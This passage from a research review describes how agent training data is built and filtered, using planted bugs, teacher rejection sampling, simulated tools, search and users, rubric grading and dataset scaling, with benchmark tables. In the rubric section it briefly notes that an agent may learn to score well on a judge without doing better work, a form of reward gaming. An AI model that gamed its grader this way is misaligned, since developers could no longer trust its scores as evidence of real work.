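The difference from the crafting study may come from the tasks. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper that is not about language models, links success on distant goals to whether the agent chooses the same action for a distant goal as it would for a waypoint on the route. Sudoku comes close to this, since an obvious cell is worth filling whether 5 or 50 remain empty. In the crafting tasks, the agent has to work out the waypoints by tracing the recipes backwards. Repairing an unfamiliar program seems closer to crafting, at least until the agent has found the fault.

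Nie and colleagues found a failure much like the one in the crafting study, but in a pre-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on table chains of 4 steps. It then completed 20 of 20 chains of that length, 5 of 20 with 8 steps, and none with 16. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same number of individual actions taken from 16-step chains, completed 17 of 20 at that length, so training on longer chains helped even without more data.

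Part of what the model lacked was the ability to select the tables it needed. When the harness hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, the model trained on 4-step chains completed 18 of the 20 long chains with no further training. This helps explain the failures but does not solve the problem, because hiding the right tables gives away part of the answer. The amount of text was not the main obstacle, since adding eight irrelevant tables to the 8-step chains hardly changed the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, distinguishes more generally between the number of steps in a task and the number of tokens a model can read.

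Developers can also build long tasks from short ones. *h1* (2025) joins school maths problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier answers, then uses RL on increasingly long chains, rewarding only the final result. The trained models improved on considerably harder problems, including competition maths. *R-Horizon* (2025) builds chains similarly. Both papers concern reasoning rather than tool use. Because both train on long chains, they show that long tasks can be easy to make, but not that a model can learn long tasks without training on them.

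Starting with a low step limit and raising it gradually may also work better than starting with a high one. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that web agents allowed 20 steps from the start of training learned to associate success with going back or trying random links, and took several rounds of training to recover. The higher limit still helped on complex sites that needed exploration, but made little difference on simpler ones.

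Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model in these training comparisons, on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks but 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. This resembles the crafting result, but the long tasks also involve different experiments, so length may not be the only cause. Adding longer trajectories to the training data didn't solve the problem. The model trained on mixed lengths chose the reference action more often (82% against 70%), yet it completed only 27 of 90 attempts across all lengths, compared with 46 for the model trained on short tasks alone. Accuracy on single steps was therefore a misleading way to compare the two datasets. The model trained on mixed lengths also produced more actions that the simulator could not parse.

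## Where do the tasks and trajectories come from?

Men and colleagues could make as many long crafting tasks as they liked, because a program could generate the recipes and check the results. But for a model to practise on real work, somebody has to supply a task, an environment to attempt it in, and a verifier to judge the outcome. For the Django login bug, the task is the text of the issue, and the environment is a container with the project as it stood before the fix and every library at the right version. The verifier is the set of hidden tests.

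SFT also needs trajectories, which come from a person or a teacher model. RL needs environments that can run thousands of attempts and a verifier that is hard to exploit.

The part of a task that is hardest to obtain depends on the kind of work. Programmers write tests for their own projects, and these serve as verifiers, so for code the hard part is building working environments. Web research uses the live web as its environment, but every search costs money. A legal memo requires little more than a folder of documents, but no program can check whether the memo is good. Methods for producing tasks and trajectories differ mainly in which parts they take from the real world and which they have a model generate.

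### Recording people

The most direct method is to record people doing tasks. For Mind2Web, Deng, Gu and colleagues asked crowd workers in 2023 to think up tasks on 137 websites and carry them out in a browser that recorded each click, selection and typed entry. This produced just over 2,000 tasks.

The tasks and actions are realistic, but people have to propose, perform and check each one. This becomes impractical for longer tasks, since a two-hour job takes two hours of skilled labour and yields one trajectory. The recordings also make a poor verifier. Mind2Web scores a model on whether it picks the same page element as the person did at each step, so a model that reaches the same goal through another menu gets no credit. The saved pages can't respond to clicks the person never made, so they can't be used for RL.

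### Keeping a teacher's successes

A strong model can produce the trajectories instead of a person. Developers run this teacher model on tasks that have a verifier and keep only the attempts that pass, which is called rejection sampling. Song, Huang and colleagues collected their software repairs this way, and Zeng and colleagues used the same method for most of their early agent data.

If one attempt costs c and the teacher passes with probability q, each kept trajectory costs c/q on average. Longer tasks usually raise c and lower q. A kept trajectory costs $2 on average if each attempt costs $1 and half of them pass, but $50 if each attempt costs $5 and a tenth of them pass.

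The method also biases the dataset towards easy tasks. Suppose the teacher attempts two issues ten times each, and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The dataset will contain about nine trajectories for the easy issue and one for the hard one. Capping the number of trajectories per issue can correct this imbalance, but the dataset will still have no examples of tasks that the teacher never solves.

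### Planting bugs in working code

A teacher still needs tasks to work on. Old bugs in public projects are an obvious source, but each comes from a different point in a project's history and may need its own environment, with libraries from that time. This is why Song, Huang and colleagues needed so many container images.

SWE-smith (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with one working environment for a project and then creates tasks by breaking the code in hundreds of ways. A language model may insert a subtle error into a function, or rewrite the function from its description and make a mistake. A script can make mechanical changes, such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. A model can also undo a past improvement. Combining several small bugs makes a harder task.

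After each change, the pipeline runs the project's existing tests and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. The failing tests become the verifier, and the original code is a known solution. A model then writes the issue text. For example, deleting the two-line check would recreate the Django login bug and make a test that counts database queries fail. Yang, Lieret and colleagues made about 50,000 tasks from 128 Python projects, or roughly 390 per project.

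Planted bugs are typically simpler than natural ones. If a script has deleted a condition, the repair is to put it back. Natural bugs often arise because two parts of a program rely on different assumptions, or because someone now wants behaviour that the original programmer never considered. The method also favours well-tested code, since a bug enters the dataset only if it makes a test fail.

### Simulating the tools and the user

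Most office software comes with no test suite, and a training run can't safely send real emails or cancel real bookings. *Kimi K2* describes a pipeline that simulates the tools and their users.

The Kimi Team collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub and used models to generate over 20,000 more. For variety, they started with broad fields such as financial trading and worked down to particular applications. They then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools, and wrote tasks for them. Each task came with a rubric listing the conditions a good attempt should meet.

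Suppose an agent for an airline has to move a customer to a later flight. One model plays the customer, with a personality and manner of speaking, and might mention the booking number only when asked. A simulator of the airline's system returns the available flights, records the change so that later calls reflect it, and sometimes returns an error. A judge model then checks the trajectory against the rubric, which might require the agent to look up the fare rules and tell the customer about the fee before changing anything. The pipeline keeps only the trajectories that satisfy their rubrics.

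All this requires little besides model calls, so it can cover thousands of applications. But because models supply the tools, the customer and the judgement, there is no outside check to catch errors they share. If the simulated booking system accepts a date format that the real one rejects, the student model learns the wrong format and the judge model marks it correct. For coding tasks, the Kimi Team used real environments in which programs run and tests pass or fail.

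### Building long tasks from pull requests

The tasks described so far usually end after one repair or one customer's request. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds longer ones from pull requests, which are sets of edits that developers propose to a shared project and others review before merging. One pull request might add a feature, a later one might repair it and another might extend it, and their comments often refer to one another.

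The pipeline draws on nine projects, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, which have 61,810 pull requests in total. It follows references in commit messages and review comments to link requests into chains of up to five. A language model then writes an instruction for each request, using the request's description and the developers' code. The instruction must explain the purpose and name the files involved without listing steps or naming functions.

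In the paper's example, a pull request changed one description in AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for groups of cooperating agents. The old description led other agents to expect answers from a fully automated stand-in for the user. The instruction explains the confusion and points to the right file, but the agent has to find the setting and write the new description itself. At the start of a chain, the agent also gets an overview of the whole chain.

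GLM-4.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, attempts the requests in order. Its starting code at stage t is

Sₜ = Bₜ ⊕ Δₜ₋₁

where Bₜ is the project's code for that stage, Δₜ₋₁ is the agent's accumulated edits from earlier stages, and ⊕ means applying the edits to the code. If the agent chooses a clumsy design in stage 1, it has to work around it or repair it in stage 3. Ordinary repair tasks have no such delayed consequences.

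GLM-4.6 also acts as the judge, comparing the agent's patch with the developers' and scoring it from 0 to 1 without running tests. The judge's instructions allow a different implementation of the same behaviour but penalise bugs and missing requirements. If the score is below 0.8, the agent gets written comments and can revise its work up to three times before the pipeline discards the trajectory.

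This avoids building a test environment for every historical version of a project, and it works in any programming language. But a judge that reads code without running it can approve a patch that would crash, and a judge with the same weaknesses as the agent may miss the agent's errors. Longer chains also fail more often. If each stage passed seven times in ten, a chain of five would pass about one time in six. *daVinci-Agency* gives low success rates as the reason for stopping at five.

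The final set has 239 trajectories, which average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, for a total of about 20 million tokens. The table compares GLM-4.6 before fine-tuning with copies fine-tuned on this set, on two variants of it and on two outside datasets. The outside datasets are SWE-smith, with trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and CC-Bench, a small set of runs by several strong models in the Claude Code harness. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long jobs that involve many applications. The average combines its score with four scores from coding and customer-service tests.

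| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Toolathlon (%) | Average of six scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Linked pull requests | 239 | 63.2 | 23.1 | 47.5 |
| Pull requests in date order | 600 | 61.6 | 21.3 | 42.5 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6 | 12.0 | 31.5 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 40.4 | 9.3 | 37.3 |

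The reported 47% relative gain is on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks, so the model went from solving about 17 tasks to 25. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this gain may be fragile. After training on filtered trajectories from a larger set of 1,181 instructions, GLM-4.6 scored 14.4% on Toolathlon, slightly below the untrained model. When trained on the unfiltered trajectories, it solved no Toolathlon tasks and only 9% of SWE-bench Verified, so even a judge that can't run the code removes a lot of harmful data.

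*daVinci-Agency* also reports a 148% improvement over GLM-4.6 trained on 66,000 SWE-smith samples, with scores of 23.1% and 9.3% on Toolathlon. This overstates the benefit of the new data, because GLM-4.6 did worse after SWE-smith training than with no extra training. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had used about 5,000 SWE-smith trajectories to raise a much weaker 32-billion-parameter model to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly what GLM-4.6 scored after its SWE-smith training, so the same source can apparently improve a weak model greatly but make a strong one worse.

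The amount of training also differed. The published settings use batches of 64 examples and two passes through the data, which gives about 7 weight updates for the 239 trajectories and more than 2,000 for SWE-smith. CC-Bench is closer in size to the 239 trajectories. Training on it left the SWE-bench score roughly unchanged but reduced the Toolathlon score to zero, which looks more like a clash of tool formats than a loss of ability.

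It is unclear how much the links between pull requests matter. Chains assembled by date alone did nearly as well on Toolathlon and SWE-bench Verified, and their lower average comes mostly from one customer-service test. The model trained on single requests did far worse, but other teams have trained good coding agents on single repairs, so the absence of chains can't be the whole explanation. The paper does not say whether that model's training trajectories passed the same filter. There is better evidence that longer trajectories help. Completing more of the requests in unfinished chains raised the average length from 59,000 tokens to 85,000 and improved some scores by up to a relative 8%, although it also gave the models 43% more text to learn from.

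GLM-4.6 produced its own training data, so the gain did not come from imitating a stronger model. The paper attributes the gain to the model's own exploration. But the judge had read the developers' solution before commenting on the agent's, so some of the developers' knowledge could have reached the trajectories.

### Moving web research off the web

Live search costs money, unlike pull requests, which are free to download. A deep research agent answers a question by searching, reading and searching again, often more than 100 times. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimates that one RL run can generate 10 million queries. Commercial search services also limit how fast queries can be sent, so beyond a certain point extra computing power doesn't speed up training.

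*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) replaces the search service with a local collection of documents, such as financial filings or scientific papers. The process starts from a set of seeds, which can be as few as 100 names or user queries. A research agent explores the documents from each seed, then uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier. Because this agent has already seen the evidence, it can write questions that would be hard for an agent that hasn't.

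Searching only the original documents would be too easy and too narrow, so the pipeline predicts what an agent might search for on each question, runs those searches once on the real web and adds the resulting pages to the collection. During training, the agent then encounters the distractions and dead ends it would find online, but every search runs locally.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with RL alone in three such environments, covering general web search, finance and science. They compared this approach with training on live search and tested the resulting models on the live web.

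| Measure | No agent training | Trained on the live web | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web | 27.5% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Search fees for training | none | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average search wait per attempt | none | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The savings allowed longer attempts during training. According to Ai2, earlier open research agents trained with context windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, some with as few as 10 tool calls per attempt. The new model trained with a window of 128,000 tokens and up to 150 calls.

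Earlier work gave reasons to expect a loss from simulation. Agents trained on a fixed local collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, have often done worse than those trained with live search. *SearchGym* identifies mismatches between questions and stored documents as one cause, because they can lead the reward to punish correct reasoning or favor an invented answer. It generates the facts, documents and questions together, so that every question has an answer in the collection. Chen and colleagues instead kept the questions fixed and changed the collection. They found that adding the predicted pages worked better than using a fixed source such as Wikipedia.

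A simulator can also make searching too easy. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), which trains agents to find information in online videos, warns that an agent may learn shortcuts that fail on real search engines, where the right video may be badly ranked or missing. It therefore randomly alters the simulated results during training. In a related result, Chen and colleagues found that agents trained with a weaker search tool searched more persistently, and were more accurate on the live web, than agents trained with a stronger one.

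Their result is good evidence that a carefully built simulation need not reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence that simulation is better than live search, because the lead is only 2.8 points and the questions came from the stored documents. An agent in the simulation could therefore always reach the evidence it needed, whereas a live search engine might never have returned it. The stored pages also don't change after the day they were collected, so agents get little practice with news or with sites that change.

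### Writing rubrics for work that no test can check

Some research questions have a short answer that a program can compare with a reference, but a program can't check a consultant's recommendation or a summary of a lawsuit this way. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL on tasks with such open-ended outputs in finance, law, consulting and operations. Like a coding task, each has an environment and an instruction, but a rubric replaces the tests.

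The main difficulty is wording the criteria. In one example, an agent prepares a note for a company's board about a new forecast. The board can approve the forecast and a general position for investor presentations now, but lawyers still have to clear the exact external wording and the projection tables. A complete answer has to make both points, in any order.

One possible criterion requires the note to use the phrase "sole forecast basis" and to put the approval request before the legal caveat. Only one of three complete answers passes, the one that resembles the author's model answer. Another criterion requires the note to provide a useful forecast update, and three incomplete answers pass, including one that never mentions the lawyers. Paper Instruments used a criterion that requires the note to separate what the board can approve now from what still needs legal clearance, and to name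 the items in each group. All three complete answers pass, and the incomplete ones fail.

A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the combined marks form the reward. Separate achievements get separate criteria, so an attempt can earn credit for one without the other. Paper Instruments argues that reliable grading depends more on where each criterion sets the boundary between met and unmet than on a stronger judge.

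The company considered taking its tasks from records of real users working with agents. Such tasks are realistic, but users leave a lot unspecified. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top 10 medical technology companies may mean the top 10 by revenue. A rubric based on that conversation would penalise an agent that ranked them by market value, an equally reasonable reading. RL also compares several attempts from the same starting point, so the developer would have to restore every file and account to the state it was in when the user made the request.

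Experts can write clearer tasks, but they are expensive, and their rubrics can still exclude good answers. Paper Instruments therefore generated all its tasks synthetically, which let it control their subject and difficulty and produce them in bulk. However, synthetic tasks are less realistic. Removing the ambiguity from a request makes the answer easier to grade, but an agent trained only on such requests gets little practice at noticing when it should ask what a phrase like "top 10" means.

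A rubric can also stop being useful as the model improves, because once every attempt meets the same criteria, they all earn the same reward. *DR Tulu* (2025), the predecessor of Ai2's simulated-search model, changes its rubrics during training to reflect what the model has newly found and how its current answers differ. *Kimi K2* trains the model on tasks with checkable results and also has it judge its own open-ended work against rubrics. Both approaches still depend on a model's judgment, and an agent may learn to score well without doing better work.

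### What the leading laboratories keep private

Nearly everything known in detail about these methods comes from academic groups, non-profits and companies that chose to publish. Even companies that release their models seldom release the data. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2's weights and an outline of its pipeline, but not the tasks or trajectories. As Raoof and colleagues pointed out, the DeepSeek V4 report has two paragraphs on training data. Readers can't work out from them how much of the model's agent data came from people, real software or simulation.

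*OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI has built a simulated internet for its agents and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without internet access. The stated purpose is containment after a security incident, but OpenAI, too, now has to make a simulated web realistic enough to be useful.

Because of this secrecy, open studies can show that a method works on a particular model, but not that the leading laboratories use it or that it would still help on top of what they already do. Paper Instruments set aside real user records because of the work needed to make them gradable, but a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users and a much larger budget might find that work worthwhile. Similarly, 239 examples may be enough to improve GLM-4.6 but add nothing to a model that has already been trained on a million private tasks.

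## Which trajectories make the best training data, and how many are needed?

A developer who can produce trajectories in bulk must still decide which tasks to use, which teacher should attempt them, and which attempts to keep. Finished datasets usually differ in all three, so comparing them rarely shows which choices matter. The most systematic public study is *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments, studying one stage of the pipeline at a time.

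For each variant, they generated 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them for 160 GPU-hours. They then ran the model three times on every task in three benchmarks: 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 similar terminal tasks with an even spread of difficulty. Except when comparing teachers, they used GLM-4.7, the successor to GLM-4.6, as the teacher and ran it in the Terminus 2 harness.

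To rank the variants, they converted each accuracy a into a standardised score,

z = (a − m) / s

where m is the mean accuracy of all the variants in that comparison on that benchmark and s is the standard deviation. They then averaged the three z-values. Without this step SWE-bench would have decided most rankings, because its scores vary the most.

### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks made the largest difference. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and SWE-smith's planted bugs ranked first overall. The model trained on them solved 32.3% of the SWE-bench tasks. The operating-system tasks from Zeng and colleagues' 2023 collection ranked last, and the model trained on them solved none. On Terminal-Bench, the best source was Super User, a website where people ask for help with their computers. The model trained on its questions succeeded in 29 of 267 attempts (10.9%),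 while the model trained on the worst source succeeded once.

No source was best at everything. Training on data from SWE-smith gave a score of only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench, and training on data from Super User gave only 13.3% on SWE-bench. A question-and-answer site about the Tezos blockchain, an unlikely source, ranked third. How tasks are prepared seems to matter as well as their subject, since tasks from Mind2Web ranked 45th but those from Zeng and colleagues' single-step version of it ranked 94th. A poor source for SFT can still be useful for RL, since the source that ranked 85th here was the best of eight that the team later tried for that purpose.

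The gaps between the top and bottom of the list are far too large to be due to chance. The order in the middle is much less reliable, because dozens of sources scored between 4% and 7% on Terminal-Bench and the standard error was usually around one percentage point.

The team then divided the 10,000 examples evenly among the best sources. Mixing the top four raised the Terminal-Bench score to 8.2%, from 4.5% with SWE-smith alone, and lowered the score on SWE-bench, which tests code repair, only slightly, from 30.7% to 29.3%. Spreading the examples over 32 sources reduced the SWE-bench score to 20.3%.

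The same experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. The model trained on SWE-smith alone scored 32.3%, 17.6% and 6.4% on the three benchmarks in the source comparison, but 30.7%, 14.8% and 4.5% in this experiment. If the two runs used the same recipe, repeating an experiment can move a score by two or three points, as much as some of the improvements the study reports.

To filter for difficult tasks, the team had GPT-5 answer each task description and kept the tasks with the longest answers, on the theory that harder tasks need more text. The model trained on these tasks averaged 17.4% across the benchmarks, compared with 14.1% for a random selection. But keeping the tasks with the shortest answers gave 16.0%, which also beat the random selection. If difficulty explained the gain, the tasks with the shortest answers should have done worse than random. Rewriting the tasks to make them harder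 or more constrained did not reliably improve results at this scale.

### Choosing the teacher

A stronger agent does not always make a better teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, was the strongest of the five candidate teachers on these benchmarks, but the student trained on its trajectories came last on all three.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks (%) | OpenThoughts-TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
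|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

The first three are too close to separate. GLM-4.7 won on the standardised score, but Kimi K2.5 had the higher plain average.

The experiment does not identify why GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories made such poor training data. One plausible reason is that OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, so the trajectories may contain the right commands but little of the reasoning behind them. In an older experiment that fits this explanation, Song, Xiong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on agent trajectories with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed the score on the kinds of task used in training (41.6 with reasoning, 41.2 without), but lowered it from 29.5 to 22.8 on unfamiliar tasks.

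The teacher's method may also matter more than its success rate. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a study called TerminalLego, in which student models learned more from trajectories that inspect the environment, act and then verify the result than the teacher's success rate alone would predict. A very capable teacher might skip the inspection because it can produce the right answer without it, but a weaker student that copies it would be acting without information it needs.

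### Longer runs and critical steps

After choosing the teacher, Raoof and colleagues tried three simple filters on its trajectories. Dropping those with fewer than five turns worked best, with an average of 19.9%. Dropping the runs that timed out gave 18.4%, and dropping those from helper agents gave 17.1%.

Longer trajectories contain more text, so the benefit could have come from more training. To check, the team built two sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 trajectories of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 trajectories chosen at random. Training on the longer trajectories still led to higher scores, 24.7% versus 19.3% on SWE-bench and 10.9% versus 7.1% on Terminal-Bench. This is good evidence for throwing out very short runs, but it does not show that 50 turns are better than 10, since both would pass the filter.

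Even a useful trajectory contains routine steps that the student can already do. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to mark at most 30% of the steps in each trajectory as critical. In these steps, the agent made a plan, picked out important information, took a decisive action or corrected an earlier mistake. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with the whole trajectory as input but computed the loss only on the marked steps. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the steps. It shows results on ten kinds of task that appeared in the training data (familiar) and four that did not (new).

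| Steps that count towards the loss | Familiar tasks (average score) | New tasks (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Critical 30% | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Random 30% | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% not marked as critical | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| 30% that the model found least predictable | 53.2 | 22.1 |

GPT-4o's choices clearly helped on familiar tasks, beating a random choice by six points. On new tasks, the random choice did almost as well. Any gain there over full trajectories may have come from imitating the teacher less closely, although a two-point difference on four kinds of task could also be chance.

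The last row shows that training only on the steps with the highest loss gave the worst results, even though the model has, in a sense, the most left to learn from them. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that a step can be hard to predict because it is important or merely because the teacher has an unusual way of doing things, and the loss is high in both cases.

These experiments used text games, simulated shopping and simple tools. Marking the critical steps of a 50-turn repair would be harder, because an edit that looks decisive at turn 13 may prove wrong at turn 15. Even on these simple tasks, the quality of the model choosing the steps mattered. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o in that role, the score on BabyAI, a grid-world game, fell from 78.9 to 67.2.

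### Keeping failed attempts

None of the filters in the OpenThoughts-Agent study checked whether the teacher model had succeeded at the task. The usual practice is rejection sampling, which keeps only successful trajectories.

The oldest problem is the bias towards easy tasks. In 2024 Song, Xiong and colleagues tried to correct it by showing GPT-4 its failed attempt and the right answer, then asking it to try again. They ran the new attempt in the real environment to check that it worked. This recovers some hard tasks, but the agent in those trajectories knew the answer in advance. *Terminal Agents* adds that keeping only successes can discard examples of recovery, for instance from failed installations.

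Verifiers also make mistakes. In *Terminal-World* (2026), four language models reviewed 300 attempts that the paper's tests had marked as failures, and judged by majority vote that 68% had completed the task. The models mostly agreed, but models can make the same mistakes, so the true share may be lower. Training the student to avoid everything in the failed attempts made it worse than leaving them out. *Terminal-World* attributes this to the many correct steps in a failed attempt, which the training penalised along with the errors.

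Careless use of failures can badly damage a model, as when GLM-4.6 collapsed after training on its own unfiltered runs, or when guesswork ruined the small models in the crafting world. Runs can instead be filtered by how the agent worked. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tried this with agents that fine-tune other language models, where bad habits include using far too little data and finishing without a final model. Filtering by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.7, compared with 26.1 for filtering by outcome. It also made the agent more dependable, with at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings, compared with 10 when filtering by outcome. However, the agent trained on runs filtered by outcome improved the model in slightly more settings (8 against 7).

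### From 10,000 trajectories to 100,000

The simplest way to enlarge a dataset is to have the teacher attempt the same tasks again. Raoof and colleagues did this with their four best sources and a larger student, Qwen3-32B. Performance stopped improving measurably between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, as the SWE-bench score rose by 3 points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by 2, both within the margin of error.

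The likely cause is a shortage of different tasks. The Tezos site supplied only 997 tasks. If each source provided a quarter of the 100,000 trajectories, the teacher model attempted each Tezos task about 25 times. The student model then trained on the whole set of trajectories five times.

To fix this, the team had a model rewrite the Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions. The underlying problems stayed the same, but the student now kept improving, gaining 7.7 points on SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Rewriting did not help at 10,000 examples, probably because each question appeared only two or three times in a set that small. It may not explain all of the later gain, because the new set also included more attempts at tasks on which a small GPT-5 model wrote longer answers.

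The paper is inconsistent about whether adding more sources, another way to increase variety, helps. Its introduction says that repeating the top few sources brought diminishing returns, so the team expanded the set. But its test at 100,000 trajectories found no reliable gain from doing so. Models trained on eight sources scored 1 to 4 points higher than those trained on four on all three benchmarks, but none of the differences was clearly beyond chance. Models trained on sixteen sources scored lower than those trained on four on all three, including a drop from 45.3% to 40.3% on SWE-bench. The final dataset used the original four sources.

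The 32B model trained on this dataset solved 54.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It averaged 44.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for Qwen3-32B before training and 40.9% for the terminal model of Pi and colleagues. The team used only two of the seven benchmarks to design the recipe, and the gains extended beyond those two. On financial research tasks, the score rose from 9.3% to 44.0%. However, the model of Pi and colleagues did much better on medical records (62.6% against 47.8%).

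More data also helped the 8B model, but much more on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories raised its SWE-bench score from 24.3% to 39.7% and its Terminal-Bench score from 7.9% to 10.9%. In the filter experiments, training on one of the 10,000-trajectory sets had already produced a Terminal-Bench score of 11.6%.

### Seventy-eight examples

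Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIMI* that agents need very little data if it is good enough. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories. Sixty of the tasks came from developers and researchers, and 18 from pull requests. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with GPT-5 in a command-line harness, repeating each one until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million.

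Training raised GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a benchmark of long software and research projects, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Another copy of the model, trained on 10,000 coding examples, reached 47.8%. The difference between the two trained copies is about 26 percentage points, which Xiao and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 53.7%.

AgencyBench has only ten tasks, though each has several parts, and they resemble the training data. The paper's example of a typical request is to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku in five stages, from drawing the board to a strong computer opponent. One of the ten test tasks is also to build Gomoku for the browser, from the basic interface to an advanced computer opponent.

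The gains on established benchmarks are much smaller. The paper reports an average of 57.2%, compared with 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but these averages include AgencyBench. On the seven other scores, which cover customer service, programming and scientific computing, the averages are 45.6% and 42.1%. Without the command-line harness, the improvement was smaller, from 48.7% to about 50%. Both models did better on these tests without the harness than with it. Much of what the model learned from the 78 examples may therefore have been how to handle long projects in that harness.

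Another problem with the comparison with larger datasets is that two of the three alternatives made GLM-4.5 worse than it was without extra training. Training on 7,610 web examples reduced its AgencyBench score to 36.7%, and training on 260 runs from CC-Bench reduced it to 29.2%. CC-Bench is a small dataset, so quantity can't explain its poor result. Both datasets were a poor match for the model or the test, as were the outside datasets in the *daVinci-Agency* study, which used 239 examples.

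### Three thousand long trajectories

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for small datasets. Its system, TerminalHorizon, tries to build tasks that can't be finished quickly. It researches a real professional problem, turns it into a terminal task and has a separate agent attempt it. If the attempt shows that the environment already contains the hard part of the solution, such as a central function in which the agent only has to change one number, the system removes that part and tests the task again. Once a task works, the system adds requirements that depend on the agent's earlier results.

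This produced 1,535 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher model, attempted each one twice, and the team kept 2,852 of the 3,070 trajectories. They averaged 52.8 turns, compared with averages of 3.9 to 15.6 when the same model attempted samples from nine other collections of terminal tasks. The teacher passed only half of a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate held throughout, at least 46% of the trajectories in the training set failed their tests.

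Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on this set. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. Its score on AutomationBench, which tests work across business software, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, although all the training tasks were in a terminal.

The team also gave both versions of the model four research problems, with a limit of 12 hours on each. One problem was to combine three-dimensional scans taken from several angles. The original model stopped after 12 minutes, after scoring well on a measure it had devised itself, which could miss surfaces visible from only some angles. The trained model worked for the full 12 hours and scored 49 out of 100, compared with the original's 22. In another problem, planning a warehouse robot's route, the original model worked for more than 11 hours and found a good solution, but then made it worse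 and submitted the worse version. Each model attempted each problem only once, so these results are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that long examples teach an agent to keep working, check its own measurements and keep its best solution. Five-turn examples are too short to show much of this behavior.

### Does the starting model explain the difference?

TerminalHorizon's model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on about 3,000 trajectories, while Raoof and colleagues' model scored 26.2% after training on 100,000. Most of that gap comes from the starting models. TerminalHorizon started with Qwen3.5-27B, which already solved 41.6% of the tasks by Alibaba's own figures. Raoof and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, which solved 7.5% in the better of their two harnesses. Training added about 19 points with the larger dataset and about 14 with the smaller one.

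Small datasets can beat large ones even when both are used to train the same starting model. These are the results Zou and colleagues collected for other training sets used with the two models, all tested in Terminus 2.

| Starting model | Training set | Trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal (Pi and colleagues) | 490,500 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | OpenThoughts-Agent (Raoof and colleagues) | 100,000 | 26.2 |
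| Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Lego | 15,400 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | SkillSynth | 10,700 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | CLI-Universe | 6,000 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | *Terminal-World* | 5,700 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Meta-Task | 3,200 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | RST | 327,200 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Universe | 32,000 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalHorizon | 2,852 | 55.8 |

With Qwen3-32B, the three smallest sets gave the three highest scores. With Qwen3.5-27B, the smallest set beat one more than 100 times its size.

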